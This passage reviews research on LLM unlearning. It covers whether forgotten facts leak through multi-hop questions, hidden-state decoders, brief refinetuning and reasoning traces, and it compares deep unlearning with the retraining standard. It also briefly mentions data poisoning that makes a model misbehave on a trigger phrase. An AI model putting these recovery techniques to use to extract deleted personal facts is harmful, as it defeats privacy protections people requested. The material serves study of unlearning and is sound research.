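Some knowledge is hard to get out of a model with any kind of question. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three models' outputs and their internal computations could rank correct answers above wrong ones. The internal computations revealed more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to get a model to talk about Stephen King, but much harder to get consistent answers about specialised subjects such as novel proteins or security vulnerabilities. If the original model does not mention a fact, the graph contains no question about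 it, and an unlearning method can appear to have removed a fact that was never tested.

All of these gaps make forgetting look more complete than it is. False facts can have the opposite effect. One model affirmed that Emad Hamdy was born in Sohag Governorate, an Egyptian province, and that the province is located in the city of Sohag, when in fact the city is in the province. The judge, told to accept both statements as true, concluded that he was born in the city. With the geography corrected, the statements imply only that he was born somewhere in the province.

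### Does the judge already know the answer?

The target facts in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* come from a graph built largely on Wikipedia, and o4-mini has probably learned many of them. It may therefore score a target higher than the listed facts justify. The researchers read its explanations for 50 targets and found no use of outside knowledge. That is reassuring, but outside knowledge can affect a score even when the explanation cites only the listed facts.

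Studies of a related task suggest that judge models may struggle to set aside what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judge models graded answers against a reference answer they were given. When the reference contradicted what a judge had learned, the judge tended to rely on its training instead. The problem almost disappeared when the reference agreed with that training, so the judges could evidently do the task itself. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o and suggests that stronger models may be more prone to it, since GPT-5.2's performance fell most when the text it was given contradicted what it had learned. Neither study tested whether a judge can set aside a learned fact while deciding if other facts imply it, which is arguably harder.

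The judge may use some outside knowledge, because a real adversary has it too. It should be able to use the general fact that volcanoes have craters, but not its memory that Mount Fuji is a volcano. To separate the two, one could replace the names in the subgraph with invented ones and have the judge score it again. If a mountain with a crater scores much lower under an invented name than as Mount Fuji, the judge was probably using its memory of Mount Fuji.

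### A second run gives a different graph

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested how stable such graphs are. They had GPT-4.1-mini generate graphs about ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German DAX 40 stock index, ten times each, with the randomness setting at zero. The graphs were similar in size but not in content. On average, only a third of all the names in any two Babylon graphs appeared in both, compared with 41% for the sitcom and 51% for the stock index. When near-identical names were counted as matches, between 58% and 69% of names had a match. One run produced 14 facts about King Hammurabi and another produced 40.

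The results depended heavily on the language and only slightly on the starting point. Across ten languages, only 22% of names had a close match, so we may learn little from a graph in English about what a model would reveal in Turkish.

This instability matters less for comparing methods than for certifying that a fact is gone. Shah and colleagues build one graph before unlearning and use it to test every method on the same questions. But a second graph might contain a route that the first one missed. Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only what several runs have in common. Intersecting runs in groups of three raised their share of close matches for Babylon from 58% to 75%. That suits someone who wants a stable picture of a model's core knowledge. A tester looking for leaks should instead combine everything that any run produced, since a single surviving route may be enough to recover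 the target.

The graphs were least stable for obscure subjects. Exact overlap for Babylon was 51% among the most popular quarter of names and 22% among names with no Wikidata entry. The latter group would include most private people who ask a company to delete facts about them.

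## Why do indirect routes to a fact survive?

An unlearned model that no longer names Stephen King as the author of *The Shining* may still name him when asked who wrote the book about Jack Torrance. One possible reason is that unlearning suppressed the fact for some wordings without erasing it. The model may also look the fact up in a different part of the network when a question takes two steps, or it may have learned the answer to the two-step question as a separate fact. A model that writes out its reasoning may recall or work out the fact as it does so. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, and some have much better evidence than others.

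### Does unlearning remove a fact or a wording?

GA and NPO make particular answers to particular questions less likely. This training does not directly require the model to change its answers when the questions are worded differently.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether the way a model learns a fact affects how easily that fact can be unlearned. They used 862 facts about 100 invented people, and TOFU's 200 invented authors. One copy of each model learned every fact from a single description, and another learned it from three paraphrases. They then used gradient ascent or task vectors to remove some of the facts, training on the original text, one new wording or several.

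The score compares how fast the model lost the target facts and the other facts as the strength of unlearning gradually increased. A score of 0.5 means that both disappeared at the same rate, and a higher score means that unlearning was more selective. On wordings the models had not seen, learning from paraphrases gave an equal or better result in 44 of 48 comparisons. But those comparisons covered only 24 settings, each scored in two ways, and on the score described here the average gain was only about 0.03, to 0.63.

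The direction of the effect is still surprising, since one might expect learning a fact in more wordings to create more routes to it. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on paraphrases learns a fact it can apply to any wording, while a model trained on a single sentence partly memorizes that sentence. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B gave the missing part of a family or biographical fact an average probability of 0.68 in an unseen wording after learning from paraphrases, and 0.47 after learning from one sentence. If different wordings draw on the same stored fact, weakening the fact in one wording should weaken it in the others. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri did not test this explanation.

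Their results also allow a rough check on how much narrow training matters. Averaged over all settings, unlearning scored 0.60 with the original text and 0.64 with several new wordings. If narrow wording were the main obstacle, the new wordings should have helped much more.

Mixing facts together in the training text was a bigger problem. When models learned from paragraphs that covered everything about a person, unlearning individual facts scored between 0.45 and 0.61. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the forget set contained all the facts about certain people instead of scattered facts, and by 0.09 to 0.14 when each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph. Real biographies usually mix facts together, which may make it harder to remove a single fact learned from them. None of these tests used multi-hop questions, so they are better evidence about rewording than about chains of facts.

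### What remains inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word, and a final step converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined whether forgotten answers remain in the hidden states. Their paper is separate from the study of supporting facts also titled *Do LLMs Really Forget?*.

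They first show that a model can hide information without losing it. Suppose that moving a hidden state in one direction raises the score of every possible next word by the same amount. The probabilities don't change, because they depend only on differences between scores. The hidden state can therefore carry the answer along that direction without any effect on what the model writes. If ε measures how unevenly the scores move, the information about the answer that reaches the output is at most

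ε² · Var(μ),

where μ is the average position along that direction for each possible answer. This limit is zero when ε is zero, however much information the hidden state contains. The proof shows that suppression without erasure is possible, but not that any particular method works this way.

To test actual models, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues trained a new final step, or decoder, for each layer to produce forgotten answers from hidden states. They used 80% of the questions in the forget set for training and the other 20% for testing. On invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, the decoder generally recovered more than the unlearned models revealed in their answers. For example, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 to a question about a news story, but the decoder read the correct year, 2005, from layer 28.

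Some of the decoder's correct answers may be guesses, since training on other answers from the same forget set could help it guess the ones it has not seen. Training the same decoder on a model that never learned the facts would be a useful control, but the main results compare the unlearned models only with the original.

Brief retraining provides better evidence that knowledge remained. NPO reduced a model's score for reproducing the forgotten news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set brought it back to 41.5. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues also developed PARS, which trains a model to make its hidden states less readable to such decoders. With PARS, the score after the same fine-tuning was 26.8. Making the hidden states harder to read also made the text harder to restore, so the decoders were probably detecting some real knowledge. The difference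 was smaller for questions about the news, where the score after fine-tuning was 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with NPO.

If a fact remains inside the model, an indirect question could elicit it, but that doesn't explain why an indirect question would work when a direct one does not.

### Does the model look the fact up in a different place?

One proposed explanation is the order in which a model performs the steps of a chain. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for these two steps in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

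Researchers used a tool called Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the hidden state represents. If the model describes John Lennon, the hidden state contained enough information to identify him. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the name linking the two facts first became readable around layer 9 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the final answer appeared around layer 13 or 14, at the end of the question. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the linking name appeared later, around layer 12.

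Biran and colleagues suspected that in these failures the model had identified the linking person too late, when the remaining layers could no longer look up the second fact. They copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue from there. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position in the question. The test was lenient, because a case counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. Still, the results suggest that the same fact can be available to some layers and not to others.

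Shah and colleagues, who built the graphs about Stephen King, applied this idea to unlearning, using the same tool to compare a direct question about the author of *The Shining* with a two-step question that starts from Jack Torrance. Answers to direct questions mostly became readable in the middle layers. With two-step questions, the linking name appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the final answer in layers 12 to 32. The researchers suggest that unlearning mostly damages the middle layers that direct questions use, while the later lookup in two-step questions survives.

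The claim that unlearning disrupts the direct route to a fact is a hypothesis. Shah and colleagues present it as a finding in their introduction, but in their analysis they call it a "candidate explanation". The second description is more accurate because they decoded the model before unlearning, so their analysis shows where answers become readable in an intact model, not which layers unlearning damages.

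There are also reasons to doubt that the hypothesis explains most leaks:

- Layers 12 to 32 include much of the middle of the network. In the work by Biran and colleagues, the final answer appeared on average before the halfway point of Llama 3 8B. Damage to the middle layers should therefore affect many two-step questions too.
- If the model writes out "*The Shining*" as an intermediate step, it then only has to answer a direct question, so the advantage of a later lookup should disappear. But prompting models to work step by step barely changed the results, and they still leaked more on two-step questions than on direct ones. This is suggestive but not decisive, because the two sets of questions cover different facts.
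- In the Castres Olympique example, the forgotten link between the club and France comes first in the chain. A late lookup can't explain that leak, though an early one that unlearning missed might.
- Qian and colleagues found that chained questions did not consistently leak more than direct ones. If a later lookup usually survived, the pattern should be more regular.

Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by intervening in an unlearned model. If it is right, restoring the original weights of the middle layers alone should bring back answers to direct questions and make little difference to indirect ones. Blocking the later lookup should stop the model from answering indirect questions and make little difference to direct ones.

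### Did the model learn the combined answer?

A model can also answer a two-step question from a memorised direct association, such as one between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Unlearning the link between the song and Lennon would leave that association intact, because the unlearning doesn't target it.

Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases from their 82,020 questions. To detect popular guesses, they asked each model for the spouse of "the performer" without naming a song. To detect direct associations, they asked for the spouse of "Imagine" without mentioning a performer. They dropped the question if the model answered either version correctly. This removed between 10% and 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The share is probably higher among questions that the models could answer correctly, because the 82,020 include many that they could not.

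The checks would miss an association that the model uses only when it sees the full question. *Hopping Too Late* gives some idea of how common such associations might be. Patchscopes detected the linking name at the end of the first phrase in 46% to 75% of the questions that models answered correctly. In the remaining cases, the model may have answered without using the linking name, or Patchscopes may have failed to detect it.

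Finding the name doesn't prove that the model used it either, since it was also readable in 41% to 78% of the questions that models got wrong. Biran and colleagues therefore also blocked information from passing between the end of the first phrase and the end of the question. With this and two decoding methods, they detected important information passing between these points in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. But the first phrase ends with the song's title, so blocking information from there would also disrupt a direct association between the song and Ono.

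Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) address the same problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. "Latent" means that the model combines the facts internally instead of writing out the steps. In unlearning, a correct multi-hop answer shows that the model kept the link it was supposed to forget only if the model combined the facts rather than using a shortcut.

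### What happens when a model reasons in writing?

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A forgotten fact can therefore appear in the trace even when the final answer does not contain it.

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning traces to TOFU's questions about invented authors and trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on them. They then compared unlearning methods that targeted the answers, the traces or both. The table shows results for removing 1% of the data, on a scale from 0 (no forgetting) to 1 (complete forgetting).

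| Unlearning method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces |
|---|---|---|
| GA on answers | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GA on traces | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GA on both | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Training on "I don't know" as the answer | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Training on traces that end in uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Training the model to answer "I don't know" produced the best score for answers and the worst for reasoning traces. The model learned to withhold the answer, but its reasoning still contained the material it was meant to forget. This suppression without erasure is unsurprising, because the training did not target the traces.

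GA worked better on the answers when it targeted only the traces, which suggests that the model relied on its reasoning to reach the answer. But the pattern reversed when Yoon and colleagues removed 10% of the data. GA then scored 0.33 for answers when it targeted traces and 0.58 when it targeted answers. They also found that some models seemed to have forgotten facts when they reasoned normally, but revealed more when they reasoned less. Written reasoning therefore cannot be the only route by which these facts survive.

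*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. RMU reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet a judge model found relevant knowledge in 19.7% of its reasoning traces, and in 31.2% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. Both percentages include traces that only ruled out a wrong option or added a relevant fact, so they don't show how often the models reached the right answer.

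Wang, Fan and colleagues developed a version of RMU, called R²MU, that also disrupts the hidden states of the traces. It reduced the share of leaking traces to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one, with little loss on tests of mathematics and science. But when Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to the invented authors in *REDaCT*, the model produced incoherent text on at least 95% of questions about forgotten authors, and it often never finished reasoning. This is compatible with the small loss in mathematics and science, because those tests measure general reasoning rather than responses about the forgotten material. Still, an unreadable trace will pass a test for leaks even if the model still has the fact.

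REDaCT leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace, and when it finds forgotten material, the system discards the rest and steers the model toward a refusal. Maccoby and Wang found no leaks in the final answers, and the score for forgetting in traces was at least 0.977. They also tested new questions that each drew on about three of the original ones. The original model leaked on all of the new questions, but with REDaCT the answers still contained no leaks, and the trace score was between 0.921 and 0.990. Because the weights are unchanged, all the knowledge must still be there, so a system that has erased nothing can get a nearly perfect result on a test of indirect questions.

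These studies don't establish how often a model deduces a forgotten fact from other facts rather than recalling it. In R-TOFU, the model had learned from traces that contained the facts, so much of the leakage is probably recall. Wang, Fan and colleagues separately count traces in which the model rules out wrong options. This is closer to deduction, but a model can also rule out an option by recalling a fact. To identify deduction, a tester could remove the supporting facts and check whether the forgotten fact also disappears from the trace.

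### How could a test tell these explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about what should stop an indirect route from working.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Unlearning suppressed only some wordings | Unlearning with more varied wordings greatly reduces leaks |
| A later lookup survived | Leaks depend on where the forgotten fact comes in the chain, and decrease when the model writes out the linking step |
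| The model learned the combined answer | The model still answers after losing both facts in the chain, mainly when training texts mention both ends together |
| The model deduces the fact in writing | Supporting facts appear in the trace, and removing them stops the deduction |

With invented facts, a researcher can rule out memorised combinations by making sure no training text mentions both ends of a chain. They could then unlearn the first fact in some chains and the second in others. If more facts leak when the forgotten one comes second, that would support the idea of a later lookup.

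For real facts, editing the model could help to distinguish a surviving link from a memorised answer. Suppose a model has unlearned that Elon Musk runs Tesla but still gives Pretoria as the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. A researcher could edit Musk's birthplace to Nairobi and ask again. If the answer changes to Nairobi, the model almost certainly still links Tesla to Musk. If it remains Pretoria, the model may have memorised the combined answer, but the edit may also have failed to carry over to indirect questions, as often happens. The researcher should therefore first make the same edit in the original model, before unlearning, and use only the questions whose answers change there.

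## What would a model retrained without the data still infer?

An unlearned model that answers a multi-hop question correctly may have retained information it was supposed to forget, or it may be giving an answer that a model never trained on the deleted documents would also give. To find out which, researchers compare it with a reference model retrained from scratch on all the data except the forget set.

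By the classical definition, unlearning succeeds if nobody can distinguish the two. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so training twice on the same data produces two slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the whole range of models that each procedure might produce. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the general form as

Dist(models after unlearning, models trained on the retain set) ≤ τ,

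where Dist measures how far apart the two ranges are and τ is the tolerance. If τ is zero, unlearning is exact. A common version borrows its measure from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individual records. For every set of possible outcomes, it requires that

Pr(outcome after unlearning) ≤ e^ε · Pr(outcome after retraining) + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

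*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls retraining the gold standard. Retraining is appealing partly because nobody has to decide which facts belong together. The forget set is a list of documents, and training on the rest determines what the model should know. Retraining also suits people who withdraw consent, since the developer ends up with the model it would have had without their data.

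### Three cases in one family

Suppose a developer must remove the influence of a blog post that says Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. A wedding notice reporting Camila's marriage to Xavier Ross stays in the retain set. The right result depends on what else the retain set contains.

| Also in the retain set | Retraining standard | Deep unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Lose the target fact | Lose the target fact |
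| An interview in which Camila names Wyatt as her child | Keep the target fact | Lose the target fact |
| A school newsletter that names Xavier as Wyatt's father | Keep both supporting facts, and give the target as often as a retrained model would | Lose the target and at least one supporting fact |

If the blog post was the only source, a model retrained without it might still predict that Camila's child has the surname Ross, but it would have no information about Wyatt. An unlearned model should be no better at recovering these facts than the retrained one.

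If the interview remains in the training data, a retrained model learns the target fact from Camila's own words. It may recall the fact less reliably than the original model, which had two sources, but an unlearned model that has lost the fact entirely no longer matches the retrained one. Deep unlearning still requires removing the fact, because it is defined in terms of facts, regardless of their source.

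The newsletter doesn't mention Camila. A retrained model would learn both supporting facts, but would name Wyatt as her child only if it combined them. The unlearned model should name Wyatt if the retrained model does. Otherwise, it should fail the direct question but still answer the two questions from which a user could deduce the target fact.

In this last case, no model can meet both standards. Removing the fact of Camila's marriage keeps the target secret, but it is over-forgetting by the retraining standard, because a retrained model would still contain that fact. The developer could reconcile the two standards by adding the wedding notice to the forget set, along with every other document that reveals the marriage.

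### Skills learned from the deleted data

Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data, with retraining as the reference. They would call most other methods suppression, editing or refusal, because a request to forget a fact leaves its scope open. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. By contrast, the effect of leaving a document out of training is, at least in principle, a matter of fact. On this view, deep unlearning is a policy about what a model may reveal.

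The retraining standard requires less forgetting than deep unlearning where facts can be deduced from retained documents, but more where the deleted data taught a general skill. The model must then lose that skill "to the extent that the retrained model lacks it". Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. It could later refuse every question in that data set and still keep the improvement. It would pass a test that used only those questions, so Yoon and colleagues want to test such models on new problems and compare the results with those of a retrained model.

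They make the same argument about poisoned data, which someone plants in a training set to make the model misbehave, for instance whenever it sees a certain phrase. Removing the influence of those examples means removing the misbehaviour, which existing methods often failed to do in research they cite.

If the retain set has plenty of other mathematical solutions, a model retrained without the forgotten data might be almost as good at mathematics, and the unlearned model would then need to lose little of its ability. Nobody can know how much without retraining or a good substitute for it.

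### Does it matter where the answer came from?

A woman hiding her child from a stalker wants the child's name to be inaccessible, whether a model learned it from a blog post or an interview. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats inaccessibility as the stronger aim for privacy, and argues that passing a benchmark such as TOFU, which compares a model with a retrained one, is limited evidence that information is inaccessible. A regulator concerned with harm to the person could reasonably take the same view.

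The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a harder case for the retraining standard, since there was no document to leave out of the training data. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model can also invent things, and may do so more often because it lacks evidence that the deleted data contained. A model that matched the retrained one perfectly could therefore still defame Holmen.

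They reply that keeping information from users is valuable and often sufficient, but is a different aim that needs its own name and tests. If the interview is authorised training data, they say, both a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to use it. This clears up the terminology but doesn't tell a developer which aim to pursue for Camila. Yoon and colleagues also object that users can often recover suppressed knowledge, but anyone who wants the name to be inaccessible would share that objection. The remaining disagreement is about cases like the interview, and depends on whether Camila is complaining that a company used a document or that a fact is available.

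### A novel and its fan fiction

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) also distinguish removing data from removing knowledge, but they study the second. They argue that people who want a model to forget a book often want it to lose whatever it generalised from the book, and that tests on the book's own sentences don't show whether it has done so.

In one paper's first experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. They scored the related fan fiction with a standard test of whether a model has trained on a text. The fan fiction sentences whose representations in the model were least similar to those of the novel's sentences appeared least forgotten, although the fan fiction builds on the novel. But the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set. A model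 retrained without the novel would still have learned the fan fiction, so by the retraining standard the fan fiction should remain familiar.

Their main experiment avoids this problem by generating new sentences:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the text to be forgotten.
2. Generate sentences that this copy finds more probable than the original model does, which suggests that they reflect something learned from the text.
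3. Rewrite them to be as unlike the text as possible in the model's internal representations, and keep the fluent ones.

Jia and colleagues did this for a novel, a set of toxic comments and material related to biological weapons. They used three models and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, and compared seven measures of forgetting on the original text and the new sentences. The averages differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%): 38 of 42 for the novel, 17 of 42 for the toxic comments and 22 of 42 for the biology material. In 68 of the 77, the new sentences appeared less forgotten than the original text.

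Some of this gap may be unrelated to the deleted text. The new sentences are fluent model-generated text, and a model that had never seen the novel might also assign them fairly high probability. A model retrained without the novel would show how high. Jia and colleagues consider retraining too expensive for language models, but their model learned the novel through fine-tuning, and the novel came out after its pretraining data ended, so they could have fine-tuned a second copy without it. Their results are good evidence that a score on deleted text poorly predicts a model's behavior on related text, but weaker evidence about how much of the novel's influence survived.

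### Do models infer what their training data only imply?

A model retrained with the wedding notice and the newsletter will name Wyatt as Camila's child only if it can combine facts from separate documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of ability in *Connecting the Dots*, a study motivated by the removal of dangerous facts from training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". That city was Paris, but no document named it, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model then answered questions about the city's name, country and typical food consistently better than the baseline, without writing out any reasoning.

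Other models learned a coin's bias from individual flips, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. The researchers also warn that the ability is unreliable, and the model failed to learn some functions at all. Each city had 5,045 training examples, far more than the few documents that might mention a private person.

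Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied a situation closer to Camila's in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, 693 pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. A two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, requires both facts. The training included such questions, with answers, for 450 pairs. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The models usually answered two-hop questions about those 243 pairs correctly if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They could answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and often when one of the facts came from pretraining.

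This suggests that a retrained model would not name Wyatt straight away but might work out the answer by reasoning in writing. Camila's case is probably harder than the ones in the experiment, because the newsletter says who Wyatt's father is, not who Xavier's child is.

Facts learned through fine-tuning may be unusually hard to combine. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered about 97% of single-hop questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining text raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2%. A retrained model might therefore infer more about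 celebrities, whose facts often appear in combination, than about private people.

Karmim and colleagues don't expect larger models to overcome this, but their largest had only 774 million parameters. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested much larger models on questions that combine real facts few texts can have mentioned together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

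| Model, answering without written reasoning | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives a model more room to compute. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted as wrong any response that returned reasoning, but there is a small chance that some stayed hidden. All the facts were well known, so the results don't show what these models would infer about someone like Camila.

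If models keep getting better at inferring facts from the remaining documents, the retraining standard will allow unlearned models to reveal more. A weak model retrained without the blog post would fail to name Wyatt, so its unlearned counterpart should fail too. A stronger model might deduce his name from the same wedding notice and newsletter, in which case the standard would allow its unlearned counterpart to name him. Camila would then lose protection even though nobody had published anything new about her.

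### The retrained model as a control

In a multi-hop test, the retrained model can serve as a baseline, like the untreated group in a medical trial. Suppose an unlearned model names the right continent for 45% of the rugby clubs whose countries it should have forgotten, and a retrained model does so for 40%. Guesses, club and continent pairs memorised from the retained documents, and deductions from those documents can explain most of the 45%, which leaves about five points as possible leakage. If the unlearned model scored only 30%, it would have lost more than the deletion required.

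Building such a reference is practical when the data is invented. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then had them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because those questions and answers are the only source of the facts, a researcher can build the reference by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining authors, without repeating its pretraining.

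For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer,

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's, and the p-value serves as the score for forgetting. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference. This doesn't prove that there is none, especially with two forgotten authors, when the test has only 40 questions to work with. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also found that the score depends heavily on whether the test uses the original answers or reworded ones. Researchers still use the comparison, and *TULIP* (2026) applies it to a data set of sales contracts as well.

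*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's reference model, which never trained on the deleted authors, still gives the correct information in a considerable share of its answers about them. The paper attributes this to similarities between the deleted and retained authors. The names may also help, because Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 choose each name to fit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth. A test that required zero correct answers would count these guesses as leaks.

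A researcher could build the same kind of control for chains of facts. For example, they could fine-tune a fresh model on everything about the families Wu and colleagues invented except the fact about Camila's child, then ask the model who her child is.

A retrained reference is rarely available for facts learned in pretraining, because retraining is expensive and the developer may no longer have the original training set-up. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model saw the deleted data, if researchers say clearly what they are. Both could mislead in a multi-hop test. A smaller model may miss deductions that a large one would make. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), for example, models with 8 billion parameters scored at best about 50% on a very simple two-hop question with three possible answers, even with all the facts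 in the prompt. Compared with such a reference, a large model's legitimate deductions would look like leaks. A copy saved early lacks any retained documents that the model saw later, which might include the newsletter.

### Can unlearning match a retrained model at all?

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods that compute their updates from the forget set alone, such as gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO), cannot guarantee a match with a model retrained without that data. Developers train modern models in stages, and two models trained on the same data in a different order differ internally. Applying the same unlearning procedure to both can make them differ more.

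The proof concerns GA on a linear regression model with many parameters, θ. Let X hold the inputs of the k examples to forget and y their correct outputs, and let η be the step size. Each step changes the parameters to

θ + (2η/k) · Xᵀ(Xθ − y).

If two models that trained in opposite orders both take this step, y cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

new difference = (I + M) · old difference, where M = (2η/k) · XᵀX.

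Every step therefore enlarges the gap along the directions that the forgotten examples involve. If the gap grows by 10% a step, it will be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Eventually the two models are too far apart for both to be close to the same reference.

GA ruins almost any model if it runs long enough, so the theorem is less surprising than it sounds. The experiments matter more because they show models diverging after only a few steps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four data sets. One data set, placed first, second, third or last, trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. They then had every model unlearn the refusals. After the same run of GA on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. For the largest models, the loss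 of accuracy in mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter model learned two wordings of the same kind of unsafe answer and then unlearned one of them. The other wording also became improbable under two of the six training orders, but survived under the other four. A developer who doesn't know a model's training history therefore can't assume that a method that removed every wording from one model will do the same in another.

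These results show that no method can guarantee a match with the retrained model if it uses only the forget set and ignores the order of training. They do not cover methods that use retained data (such as gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set), models trained with later deletions in mind, or certified procedures that rely on stronger assumptions.

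## Can everything that should be forgotten be specified?

Under the retraining standard, a forget request is a list of documents. Deep unlearning also requires someone to identify the facts from which people could work out the target. It may be impossible to list them all, because the list would have to account for every rule of inference, every good guess, every name and language, everything users already know and everything anyone publishes later. Since almost any fact makes a target slightly more or less likely, a complete list might include most of what the model has learned.

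### What would a complete list have to anticipate?

Wu and colleagues wrote 48 rules to cover family relationships among 100 invented people. Inferences about a real family can also draw on surnames, addresses, wills or who collects a child from school, so a developer could never be sure the list of rules was complete. Hase and colleagues raise a similar problem for knowledge editing, where some edits have many consequences that nobody knows.

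Even a finished list might not be enough. Eiter and Kern-Isberner point out in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective* that in first-order logic, which allows statements about "every" or "some" individual, no algorithm can determine in all cases whether a conclusion follows from given premises. This problem is less serious than missing rules, and a developer can avoid it by using simpler rules. The family rules, for example, connect a fixed number of people through a fixed number of relations, so a computer that keeps applying them eventually runs out of new conclusions.

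Most everyday inferences are only probable, and weak clues can add up. Suppose a user knows that Camila Flores's child is one of 1,000 pupils at a school, but not which one. The model retains ten facts about Wyatt Ross, a pupil there, such as his neighbourhood and hair colour, and each fits what the user knows about Camila well enough to double the odds that he is her child. One such fact raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. All ten, if independent, multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 51%. A developer who checked the facts one at a time would find nothing worth removing. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for databases, where a system that treats each connection as either certain or absent will delete too much or ignore weak connections that matter in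 combination.

Deleting more facts can sometimes make forgetting less safe. Eiter and Kern-Isberner discuss a rule that treats students as single unless there is evidence that they are married. Adding the fact that a student, Sam, is married withdraws the conclusion that Sam is single, and deleting that fact restores the conclusion. Likewise, if the model can report that Xavier Ross had an earlier wife, users have some reason to doubt that his son is Camila's. Removing the earlier marriage would make the target easier to guess. A deductive closure can't represent this, because removing premises never adds a conclusion.

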